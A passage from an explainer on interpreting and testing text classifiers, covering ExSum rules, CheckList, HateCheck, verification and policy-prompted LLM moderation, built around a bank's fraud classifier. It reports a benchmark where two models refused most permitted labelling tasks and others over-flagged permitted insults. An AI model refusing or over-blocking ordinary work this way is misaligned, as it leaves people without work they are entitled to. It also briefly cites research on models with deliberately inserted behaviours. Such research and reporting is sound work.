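| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

The first range is wrong for 97% of the words it covers. The reader was right that very positive words are more likely than others to get such a high score, but hardly any of them do. The second range is usually right, but only because it includes most scores, even some slightly negative ones.

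Several rules can be combined into a union, which is itself a rule. In precedence mode, when two rules apply to the same word, only the one with higher priority is used, so a rule for positive adjectives can override one for positive words in general. In intersection mode, the score must satisfy both rules. If verbs should score between −0.4 and 0.4 and strongly positive words between 0.3 and 1, a strongly positive verb should score between 0.3 and 0.4. Zhou and colleagues never found intersection mode preferable in their experiments.

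### Nine rules for a sentiment classifier

The researchers wrote nine rules for the RoBERTa classifier using 300 sentences from SST-2, then tested them on the other 1,910. They widened each range until its validity was about 90%:

| Words | Predicted range | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | −1 to 0.002 | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 91.6% | 83.5% |
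| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| People's names | −0.06 to 0.1 | 90.9% | 28.4% |
| Stop words | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| Words without sentiment | −0.15 to 0.15 | 90.0% | 15.6% |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 91.7% | 31.4% |

On the held-out sentences, the union covered every word, with 89.4% validity and 26.2% sharpness. This sharpness means that a randomly chosen word's score would fall in the predicted range about 74% of the time, so knowing which rule applies to a word improves the prediction by only about 16 percentage points. That gain is useful because it removes around 60% of the errors, but Zhou and colleagues call the understanding crude.

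Some rules are much more informative than others. The classifier treats strongly negative adjectives fairly consistently, but the range of scores for weakly positive words is so wide that the rule is almost uninformative. Negation words nearly always got negative scores, whatever they modified. Names of actors and directors were better described as having small scores than as having positive ones, which the researchers had expected after a first look.

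The most surprising result is for stop words, which are frequent words with little content, such as "the" and "of". The rule also includes punctuation and pronouns, so it covers nearly half of all words. A sentiment classifier should give them scores near zero, but only 64% were between −0.05 and 0.05, and some had more influence than words with strong sentiment. Highlighted stop words are therefore common in the explanations, though many people would dismiss a red "the" as noise.

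Their scores also tended to be positive. Zhou and colleagues think this is because SHAP masks words, which makes sentences ungrammatical, and the classifier scores ungrammatical sentences as more negative. If so, the pattern comes from the masking and doesn't show that the classifier scores real reviews with poor grammar as more negative.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated less careful readers, who infer the ranges from the explanations of 1, 10 or 30 sentences. With one random sentence, the inferred range for positive words was valid 45% of the time on average, but this varied greatly with the choice of sentence. With 30, validity reached 82%. For stop words, 30 sentences gave 86% validity and 24% sharpness, not far below those of the carefully written rule. Writing a separate rule for every word in the 30 sentences produced more than 500 rules, often with very different ranges for similar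 words.

### Rules that depend on other words

The second experiment used a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The scores came from LIME. A word's effect here should depend on whether it also appears in the other question, so the researchers wrote rules with ranges that depend on other scores. If $u$ and $v$ are matching words, the rule predicts

$$e(u)\in[\,e(v)-\alpha,\ e(v)+\beta\,]$$

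Margins of 0.07 were enough for 90% validity when the model predicted that the questions had different meanings, but they had to be 0.18 when it predicted that the meanings were the same. Words with no match in the other question usually counted against a prediction of "same", with scores between −0.35 and 0.01, but only when the model predicted "different". When it predicted "same", the researchers found no useful range and dropped the rule. They suggest that "different" is the model's default, while a prediction of "same" needs many parts of both questions to fit together, in ways that vary with the sentence.

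The final union had 11 rules, with 90.0% validity and 29.1% sharpness on about 40,000 held-out examples. The researchers compared it with rules based on each word's average score, with ranges set to give almost the same sharpness:

| | Rules | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 11 | 100% | 90.0% |
| One average per word | over 2,000 | 82.3% | 84.4% |

The averages had 90.8% validity on the sentences used to compute them, which partly reflects memorisation. They also gave no prediction for words absent from those sentences. The main problem is that an average ignores context, which determines whether a word has a match.

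The same reasoning applies to a word with several senses. Suppose 280 of 400 uses of "charge" in the bank's test messages concern payments and 120 concern batteries. A rule that "charge" scores at least 0.10 is valid for 266 of the payment uses and 54 of the battery uses, or 80% overall. If the bank wrote one rule per sense, the payment rule would be valid 95% of the time. A second rule, that "charge" scores between −0.05 and 0.05 in messages about batteries, might be valid for only 60 of the 120. The bank would then know that its classifier often fails to separate the senses, which it could not tell from the 80% alone.

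ExSum can't discover a word's senses. Somebody has to supply a feature that distinguishes them, as the researchers did with sentiment ratings and matching words. Each union took them about three hours, even with software that highlighted uncovered words and tuned the ranges. The researchers also suspect that scores for single words limit how good any such summary can be, because they leave out interactions between words.

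The wording of a condition also matters. In a smaller experiment, the researchers predicted that a negated review would get the opposite label, but this happened only 30.4% of the time. The cause was often the program that wrote the negations. For example, it rewrote "the dumbest, sketchiest movie on record about an aspiring writer's coming-of-age" so that the film was "not an aspiring writer's coming-of-age". A rule about negating the opinion in a review would have been a better test than one about negating any part of it.

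### Extracting rules automatically

Three hours is not long for an important classifier, but a bank that retrains every month would want to automate the work. Most automatic methods train a small set of if-then rules to imitate the classifier's labels, and measure fidelity, the share of labels the rules reproduce.

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, derived rules from a small network that sorts newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. They used gradients to find whether each word counted for or against the predicted class, kept the 1,000 most useful words and ran a standard rule-learning program. One rule, that "battery" indicates electronics, was right for all 23 posts it covered. A longer rule combined the presence of "used" with the absence of eight other words, including "key", a sign of cryptography.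 Others relied on "just" and "don't", so function words mattered here too.

The rules reproduced the network's labels with an F1 score of 0.80. This is a best case because the researchers ran the program many times with different settings and kept the best result for each class. Scores varied considerably between runs. Nearly equally good sets of rules agreed on at least 94% of posts, but the sets for cryptography shared only about half of their rules. Two analysts could therefore explain the same network in quite different ways that are about equally accurate.

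A rule about "key" is also as ambiguous as the word itself, which could refer to encryption or to a keyboard. In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) replaced single words with groups of related words, which they found by statistically analyzing which words occur together. They then trained decision trees with at most 32 rules to imitate logistic regression models.

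Across nine datasets, groups raised fidelity by six percentage points on average. But seven of the datasets recorded behaviour, such as Facebook likes, and the gain came from those. On the two text datasets, the change was negligible:

| | Fidelity: words | Fidelity: groups | Stability: words | Stability: groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about airlines | 90.5% | 90.8% | 33% | 18% |
| Newsgroup posts | 96.4% | 96.1% | 26% | 16% |

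Stability, the overlap between the features in rules extracted from different samples of the training data, fell on both. The fidelity for newsgroup posts is also less impressive than it looks. The task was to find posts about atheism, which made up about 4% of the data, so a single rule that no post is about atheism would have reached about 96%.

The method has another drawback for ambiguous words because it assigns each word to exactly one group, to make the groups easier to interpret. "Charge" would have to join either the words about payments or the words about batteries, and every rule that used that group would sometimes count the word in the wrong sense.

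Other methods combine explanations of single texts. Ribeiro and colleagues pick a few anchors that together cover as many cases as possible, and ten anchors covered about half the cases in the re-arrest data. *CFIRE* (2025) merges attributions into one rule per class, in the form "these conditions, or those". It assumes that every input has the same numbered features, which suits tables better than texts. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) uses SHAP to guide the search for rules and tests the result on language models with deliberately inserted behaviours. This is a stronger test than fidelity alone because the researchers know which rule the method should find.

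The newer *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from language models that have been fine-tuned as classifiers. Its variables are named after words but come from the model's internal activity, so a variable can be active when its word is absent from the text. On six two-label tasks, a single variable reproduced 76.7% of the decisions on average, and 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. Such a variable might detect that a message is about batteries even if the message never mentions them. However, if the variable were named "charge", staff would still have to work out which sense it represented.

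Rules in ordinary sentences can avoid this problem, because "the customer disputes a payment" specifies the sense. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, study language models that evaluate texts in place of human annotators. Their method uses concepts to explain individual decisions, then groups, summarises and checks these explanations to form a general policy. They report that the policies closely match the models' decisions. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses a language model to learn rules in ordinary language from labelled texts, then gives them to the classifier as its instructions. The same rules serve as the explanation, but a language model may not follow its instructions, so the bank would still have to measure how often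 the rules predict the model's labels. It would also have to check that people and the model interpret phrases such as "disputes a payment" in the same way.

### Accurate rules for unacceptable models

A rule can describe a classifier accurately even when the classifier should not be used. Under one anchor, the re-arrest model predicts "re-arrested" for a black, unmarried man with one to five previous offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. The anchor's high precision made that conclusion more secure.

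The same applies to rules about scores. Suppose the bank finds that "Nigeria" raises the fraud score by at least 0.2 in 97% of the messages that mention it. This rule is excellent by ExSum's measures if few other words score so highly, but the classifier could still be raising false alarms about ordinary travel questions. A rule can also have low validity without the classifier being at fault. If the model separates the senses of "charge", a single narrow range of scores for the word should fail.

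Sushil and colleagues say that their rules should mimic the network and may not match human intuition. Zhou and colleagues likewise note that people can come to understand a model by correcting their expectations, for example by learning that punctuation affects its output. Whether punctuation *should* affect a fraud score is a separate question, which the bank can answer only by deciding what output it requires.

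## Writing use-case rules and testing a classifier against them

A use-case rule is a written requirement on a classifier's output in a particular deployment, stated so that examples can test it. Anchors and ExSum describe what a classifier does, whereas a use-case rule states what the bank needs it to do. Explanations can still suggest which rules to write. The procedure has six steps:

1. Staff inspect explanations of real messages, including some that the classifier got wrong.
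2. They form a suspicion about a fault.
3. They write a requirement that the classifier will break if the suspicion is right.
4. Domain experts, in this case fraud investigators, approve the requirement or correct it.
5. Staff test the classifier on fresh examples, meaning ones that nobody used to write the rule or train the model.
6. If the classifier fails, the bank revises the model. If a "failure" turns out to be the right answer, it revises the rule.

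Suppose the classifier flags "My phone won't hold a charge, so I can't open your app" with a score of 0.62, and the heat map gives "charge" +0.35. Staff suspect that the classifier treats every "charge" as a payment, so they write a rule that it must never flag a message in which "charge" refers to a battery. A fraud investigator rejects this wording because a customer might write "My phone was on charge when somebody took it and emptied my account", which uses the battery sense but reports fraud. The approved rule therefore covers only battery-sense messages that don't otherwise report fraud.

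The rule refers to messages and labels, not to word scores, because the scores can change whenever the bank retrains the classifier.

### Four rules for the bank

| Rule | Test message | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Battery: don't flag a message for mentioning a battery charge | My phone won't hold a charge, so I can't open your app | Not flagged |
| | Can I charge my wheelchair at your Leeds branch? | Not flagged |
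| | My phone was on charge when somebody took it and emptied my account | Flagged |
| Double charge: don't flag a customer who only denies one | I was not charged twice | Not flagged |
| | I've checked again and you didn't charge me twice, sorry | Not flagged |
| | I was not charged twice, but I never made this payment | Flagged |
| Name: a new customer name moves the score by at most 0.05 | I never made this charge. Emma Clarke → Bill Okafor | Scores within 0.05 |
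| | Please send me a new PIN. Grace Lee → Mohammed Khan | Scores within 0.05 |
| Referral: send a message to a person if it has two open readings that need different labels | I had nothing to do with this charge | Sent to a person |
| | I had nothing to do with this card payment | Flagged |
| | What is this charge for? | Not flagged |

The tests that require a flag are necessary because a classifier that never flagged anything would pass most of the others. Similarly, a service that sent every message to a person would pass the first referral test.

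The double-charge rule needs the investigators' judgement. A customer who writes "I was not charged twice, I was charged three times" also denies a double charge, and the investigators would have to decide whether repeated charges by a shop count as fraud or a billing error.

The names "Bill" and "Grace" are in the tests because both are also banking words. The choice of a 0.05 tolerance depends on how the bank uses the scores. If investigators deal with the highest scores first, a name that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.60 will delay a customer's case even though the label stays the same.

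The referral rule applies to the whole service, since a classifier with two labels can't refer a message. To pick the test messages, the bank could ask two investigators to read each candidate separately, and use the message only if both find the same two readings. It can't pick them by looking for scores near 0.50, because a classifier can give an ambiguous message a score of 0.95.

### What 60 passes prove

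Suppose the bank draws 60 battery messages at random from last year's post, leaving out any that report fraud, and the classifier flags none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of 60 passes is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 0.049$$

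A classifier that wrongly flags 4.9% of battery messages would still pass all 60 tests one time in twenty. If the bank receives 2,000 battery messages a year, that rate would produce about 97 false alarms. To lower this upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 1%, the bank needs 299 tests without a failure. A single failure in 60 tests would raise the limit to 7.7%.

The calculation is wrong if the tests aren't independent. Suppose staff write six sentences and insert ten device names into each, from "phone" to "toothbrush". If the classifier's answer depends only on the sentence, these 60 tests count as only six, and six passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%.

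The limit also applies only to messages like those sampled, so a test on last year's messages doesn't cover a new product that customers start writing about next spring. Messages that staff invent are not a random sample of real ones, so passing 60 of them doesn't establish a limit on the failure rate in real use, although failing even one reveals a fault. If the bank retrains the classifier until it passes the same 60 messages, they are no longer fresh, and the bank needs new ones.

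### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this kind of testing from software engineering. Their method, CheckList, treats the model as a sealed box. The tester fills in a grid with a row for each capability the model needs, such as handling negation or names, and a column for each of three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels, like the bank's battery tests.
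- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same, like the name tests.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output a certain way. The bank could add "I never made this payment" to a message and check that the fraud score doesn't fall.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so the bank could run them on thousands of unlabelled messages. Both types come from metamorphic testing, a software technique that *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies to newer models. In CheckList's invariance tests, a model fails only if its prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. The bank's name rule is stricter, since a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.60 would break it even if the label stayed the same.

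Testers write templates with slots, so that one template generates "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences. They use RoBERTa to suggest words for the slots. Its suggestions for "I really ___ the flight" included both "enjoyed" and "regret", so a person has to sort them.

The researchers tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SST-2. These are some of the failure rates:

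| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" must not come out as negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" must not come out as negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| A new person's name must not change the result | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| A new place name must not change the result | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

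BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, so its ordinary accuracy did not show how often it would fail when the negation came at the end. The systems date from 2019, and their failure rates are weak evidence about today's systems, but any classifier could be worse at a specific ability than its average accuracy suggests.

Tests can be wrong too. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests that required "neutral" for sentences such as "That is a private aircraft". It had learned only from positive and negative examples, so these tests mostly measured the lack of a third label. The paper's table of examples also gives "negative" as the expected label for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." This is presumably a misprint, but a second reader should catch such mistakes before anyone blames the model.

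The researchers then checked whether CheckList helps people find faults. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service came up with roughly 30 tests and, with help, implemented about 20. The team already tested its model extensively, including on negation, but still found many bugs it hadn't known about. It also suggested testing sentences such as "There was no air conditioning", which are complaints only because people expect air conditioning.

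In a second study, 18 people with some experience of language processing had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. The researchers divided them into three equal groups:

| Average per person | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
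| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounts for most of the improvement in bugs found, and the templates added little. With six people per group, the small difference between the last two columns could easily be chance. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a new rater's totals were nearly identical. The list contained only reminders of language features, with no explanations of the model. The bank should therefore test negation, names and word senses even if no heat map highlights them.

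### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, applied the same approach to hate speech and took much more care over expert approval. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried about counter-speech, in which people quote or mention hate to condemn it, so the researchers wrote tests for it. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

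From 59 candidate tests they kept 29, of which 18 contain hateful cases and 11 contain harmless cases that resemble them. Five annotators labelled every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the case and all others from the same template, which left 3,728. They then tested two BERT classifiers trained on different sets of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the share of cases each system got right:

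| Test | Cases | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 2,563 | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Slurs used as insults | 144 | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Harmless words spelled like slurs | 30 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 33.3% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 133 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
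| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective was the best system at recognising hate but almost always flagged negated hate. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it labelled nearly everything harmless, and it missed 91% of the hateful cases. The bank's rules therefore need tests that the classifier passes only by flagging the text.

"I had this queer feeling we were being watched" contains a harmless word that is spelled like a slur. Such cases are the most similar to "charge", because the neighbouring words show which sense is meant. The first three systems got about two-thirds of these right, but with only 30 cases, the differences between those systems mean little. All four systems did much worse on reclaimed slurs than on slurs used as insults, and Röttger and colleagues infer that the systems partly follow simple keyword rules.

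HateCheck's annotators agreed almost perfectly, whereas the community members who judged real posts with reclaimed slurs in 2026 barely agreed at all. HateCheck was designed to include only short texts with a clear label, which largely explains the difference. A classifier that passes has therefore handled the easy cases, and Röttger and colleagues similarly warn that a good result shows only the absence of one particular weakness.

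### Newer tests of the same kind

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three language models and averaged the results over several definitions of hate speech. On negated hate, Llama-3 was wrong 37% of the time and Flan-T5 22%, compared with about 87% for the older BERT classifiers. But on counter-speech that quotes hate, Llama-3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%, all worse than either BERT classifier. A newer model can fix one of the bank's problems and not another, so the bank should repeat all its tests when it changes models.

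*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) provides tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and local experts chose which groups to cover. OpenAI's o3 did best, with F1 scores between 80% and 89%. For models without extra training on hate speech, counter-speech was again the hardest test, and negated hate was also difficult.

The researchers also had a language model write about 20,000 test cases, and native speakers checked 100 in each language. On average, 72% passed every check, compared with 83% or 89% of the cases built from translated templates (the paper gives both figures). Cases most often failed the check on whether they tested the intended behaviour, which only 47% passed in Indonesian and 70% in Thai. If the bank uses a language model to write battery messages, somebody must check that each one is about a battery.

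Both SEAHateCheck and the earlier *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, dropped the tests of reclaimed slurs and of harmless words spelled like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Tests of ambiguous words stop working when they are translated. German uses different words for a bank charge and a battery's charge, but "Ladung", the word for a battery's charge, can also mean a cargo or a court summons. A bank with German customers would have to look for ambiguous German words instead of translating its tests of "charge".

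*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) extends the approach to systems that write free text, where a program can't always check whether an answer is right. It allows a language model to grade answers, but only alongside automatic checks and human judgement, because such graders have biases. It also calls for repeat runs, which the bank would need if its classifier could label the same message differently on different days.

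### When the explanation is wrong

The result of a test doesn't depend on the explanation that prompted it. Suppose the +0.35 for "charge" came from the way the explanation method masks words, and the classifier actually flagged the message because of "can't open your app", a phrase that is common in reports of hijacked accounts. The battery tests would still measure how often the classifier wrongly flags battery messages. Staff can therefore use an explanation to decide what to test without first proving that it is faithful, which is hard to do.

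This argument is sound, but it applies only to the tests that somebody runs. In the example, 60 battery messages that never mention the app might all pass. Staff would then conclude that the false alarm was a one-off, while customers locked out of the app kept triggering more false alarms. A misleading explanation can also lead staff to the wrong fix. If the battery tests did fail, adding battery messages to the training data might do little for the messages about the app.

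In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal unsuspected faults in image classifiers. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same mark to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class.

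When an image contained the tag, heat maps usually highlighted it for faulty models, but they also tended to highlight it for sound models that ignored it. For images without the tag, the heat maps did not clearly show that the model was faulty. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some of the participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers:

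| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, but the medians are slightly more favourable. People who had a heat map but no warning rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, whereas people with no explanation rated the two the same. Still, the faulty model's 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team that felt neutral about a model might well release it. Only people with both a warning and concept scores clearly turned against the faulty model. Concept scores measure how far the output depends on a concept that the user defines, so somebody has to think of the shortcut before they can test for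 it.

The evidence for text is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues report that *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* ran similar experiments on text classifiers and found that a method's success depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts after all.

Suspicions about a classifier can also come from the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model unlabelled training examples and asked it to suggest surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. They kept the patterns that were statistically associated with a label. They then had a second model edit texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

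On MNLI, an inference task like SNLI, this procedure produced ten suspicions, of which nine proved right for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten in the training data, yet neither model depended on it. The bank shouldn't assume that a classifier has a fault because a pattern is common in its data, or that two classifiers trained on the same data have the same faults.

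On two sentiment datasets, the procedure confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, all of which were based on particular words. BERT may still use sentiment words, since the edits had to preserve the sentiment. For example, replacing "wonderful" with "superb" would remove the pattern but leave the classifier just as much evidence.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't compare their method with heat maps, so the study doesn't show which is the better source of suspicions about a classifier. They also acknowledge that their method can find only patterns that fit in a short program. Such a program can look for "charge" near "battery", but it can't recognise the battery sense of "charge" in "It was on charge all night and it's still dead".

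Their method can't replace the investigators either. They define a spurious correlation as any association between a feature of the text and a label. By that definition, "unauthorised" would count as spurious in the bank's data, although it is good evidence of fraud. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding what is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

Explanations, word lists and data patterns miss different faults, so the bank should use all of them, along with customer complaints, to identify possible faults. Staff should also label a random sample of messages every month. A random sample is an inefficient way to find rare faults, but it doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions, so a misleading heat map can't bias it.

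### Testing and formal verification

A test covers only the messages in it. Formal verification, by contrast, proves that a model meets a requirement for every input in a defined set. Most of this work on text concerns small changes to a message. *S-GBT* (2026) gives each word $w_i$ a set of synonyms $\mathcal{S}(w_i)$ and considers every message that results from swapping words for their synonyms:

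$$S_{adv}(x)=\{\langle w_1',\dots,w_N'\rangle \mid w_i'\in\mathcal{S}(w_i)\cup\{w_i\}\}$$

The aim is to prove that the classifier gives the same correct label to every version of a message made by swapping in synonyms. A 20-word message with four synonyms per word has about 95 trillion versions, far too many to run.

One solution is interval bound propagation, which *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied to text classifiers. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take, one layer at a time. If the highest calculated fraud score is 0.42 and the bank flags messages at 0.50, no combination of synonyms can trigger a flag. A highest calculated score of 0.58 would be inconclusive, because the calculated range can be wider than the network's actual range. The paper described scaling such proofs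 to large models as an open challenge.

*CluCERT* (2025) uses randomized smoothing, which suits language models better because it needs only their outputs. The method makes many copies of a message, replacing some words with similar ones, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, not to the original classifier, so the bank would have to classify many copies of every message in normal use.

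A proof is useful only if it covers the right inputs, and words with several meanings can introduce the wrong ones. *S-GBT* takes a word's synonyms from its nearest neighbours among the stored word vectors. "Charge" has one stored vector for all its senses, so its neighbours could include both "fee" and "accusation". If the bank proved that "I dispute this charge" keeps its label with either replacement, it would have proved that the classifier ignores the difference between a fee and an accusation, which it is supposed to detect.

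A small change in spelling can also change what a sentence means. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers guarantees against a limited number of character edits, which are useful for typing errors. But a single edit turns "I never made this charge" into "I never made this change". *NLP Verification* (2024) instead defines regions around the vectors of sentences with similar meanings. These regions can fail to match the sentences they are meant to represent, a problem the paper calls the embedding gap.

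Nobody can write a formula for every message about a battery, every denial of a double charge or every message with two open readings, so the bank can only test those rules. The name rule is different because a list of names is finite. If the bank has 20,000 customer names, it can run one message with each name and compare the highest and lowest scores. If the gap is no more than 0.05, the bank has proved the rule for that message and those names, without any special method.

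## Language models that classify from a written policy

A company no longer has to train a classifier to sort its messages. It can give a general language model its rules and a message, and ask for a label. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the input as

$$q=\text{instruction}+\text{policy}+\text{content}$$

The model returns a label $y$, its written reasoning, and the label's probability $P_\theta(y\mid q)$, where $q$ is the model's input and $\theta$ is its parameters. A trained classifier takes only the message as input.

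The bank could put its rules in a prompt and ask a language model for a label, a one-sentence reason and the deciding rule. For "My phone won't hold a charge, so I can't open your app", the model might return the label "other", the reason that "charge" refers to a phone battery, and the battery rule. The reason identifies the sense of "charge", which a heat map cannot do.

The model now receives the rule as input as well as being tested against it, so staff can change the policy by editing a sentence. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) welcomes this, but warns that a policy may not convert accurately into a prompt and that models are sensitive to a prompt's structure and formatting. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the model also receives instructions from its developer, which take priority over the customer's. It considers the approach too unstable to use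 without thorough evaluation. The bank therefore still needs its functional tests and should rerun them after every edit. A test message used as an example in the prompt no longer counts as a test.

### Ambiguous words in the policy

Suppose a bank's policy is to flag messages in which the customer "disputes a charge". Read literally, this includes a customer who is contesting a criminal charge and needs six months of statements for his solicitor. A rule about "unauthorised charges" could also cover a fee for an unauthorised overdraft. The model may work out what the bank meant, but replacing "charge" with "card payment or transfer" would remove the doubt.

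*CoPE* (2025) presents a small model that labels content according to a supplied policy. The paper explains that such policies grow long because large platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion, so policy writers keep adding exceptions for difficult cases.

Some policy words have no unambiguous synonym. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on the policy of Bluesky, a social network that labels some posts "rude". The version they compiled defines "rude" as crude or disrespectful language without a constructive purpose. A note allows crude language that doesn't attack a person or group, such as swearing in excitement. The note helps, but the model still has to decide whether a post attacks anyone.

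### The same comments under four sets of rules

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested whether models change their labels when the rules change. They took 2,000 English comments and judged each one under four sets of rules, which allow anything they don't forbid:

| Setting | What the rules forbid |
|---|---|
| News livestream | Hate about nationality, sexual orientation or religion; class discrimination; immoral behaviour |
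| Esports chat | Hate about sexual orientation or religion; insults about gender; disability discrimination |
| Shopping reviews | All insults; immoral behaviour; hate about nationality or sexual orientation |
| Coding forum | Prejudice about gender or nationality; insults about appearance; all hate |

"You're a complete clown" therefore breaks the rules only in a shopping review.

The researchers tested more than 20 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They excluded two open models from OpenAI that often refused to answer. The smaller one refused about 94% of the comments under three of the four rule sets. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the highest average F1 scores. The paper gives exact figures for some of the others:

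| F1 score | News | Esports | Shopping | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

Dong and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. In one example that fits this explanation, GPT-4o mini flagged a tweet that called a woman an abusive name, on the grounds that the news rules did not permit insults. Those rules did permit insults, and GPT-4o labelled the tweet correctly.

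The differences between the columns are weaker evidence. F1 depends on how many comments break the rules, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model catches 80% of forbidden comments and wrongly flags 20% of permitted ones. Its F1 is 0.80 if half the comments are forbidden, but 0.62 if only a fifth are. The shopping rules probably forbid more of the benchmark's comments than the esports rules do. General insults, which only the shopping rules forbid, occur in 591 of the 2,000 comments, while insults about gender, the most common offence under the esports rules, occur in 176. The slang of esports chat, which the researchers also blame, can't explain the difference in scores, because the models judged the same comments in every setting.

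The labels used as correct answers are also open to question. DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o voted on them, and people decided only when all three disagreed. These three were also among the models tested, so the benchmark may favour them.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models by 0.03, and by 0.07 under the coding rules. Extended reasoning lowered scores on a separate task of listing every violation in a text, and Dong and colleagues recommend turning it off. With changing rules, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average from 0.60 to 0.65, though it took seven times as long, and lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may follow unusual rules better.

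### Written instructions or worked examples

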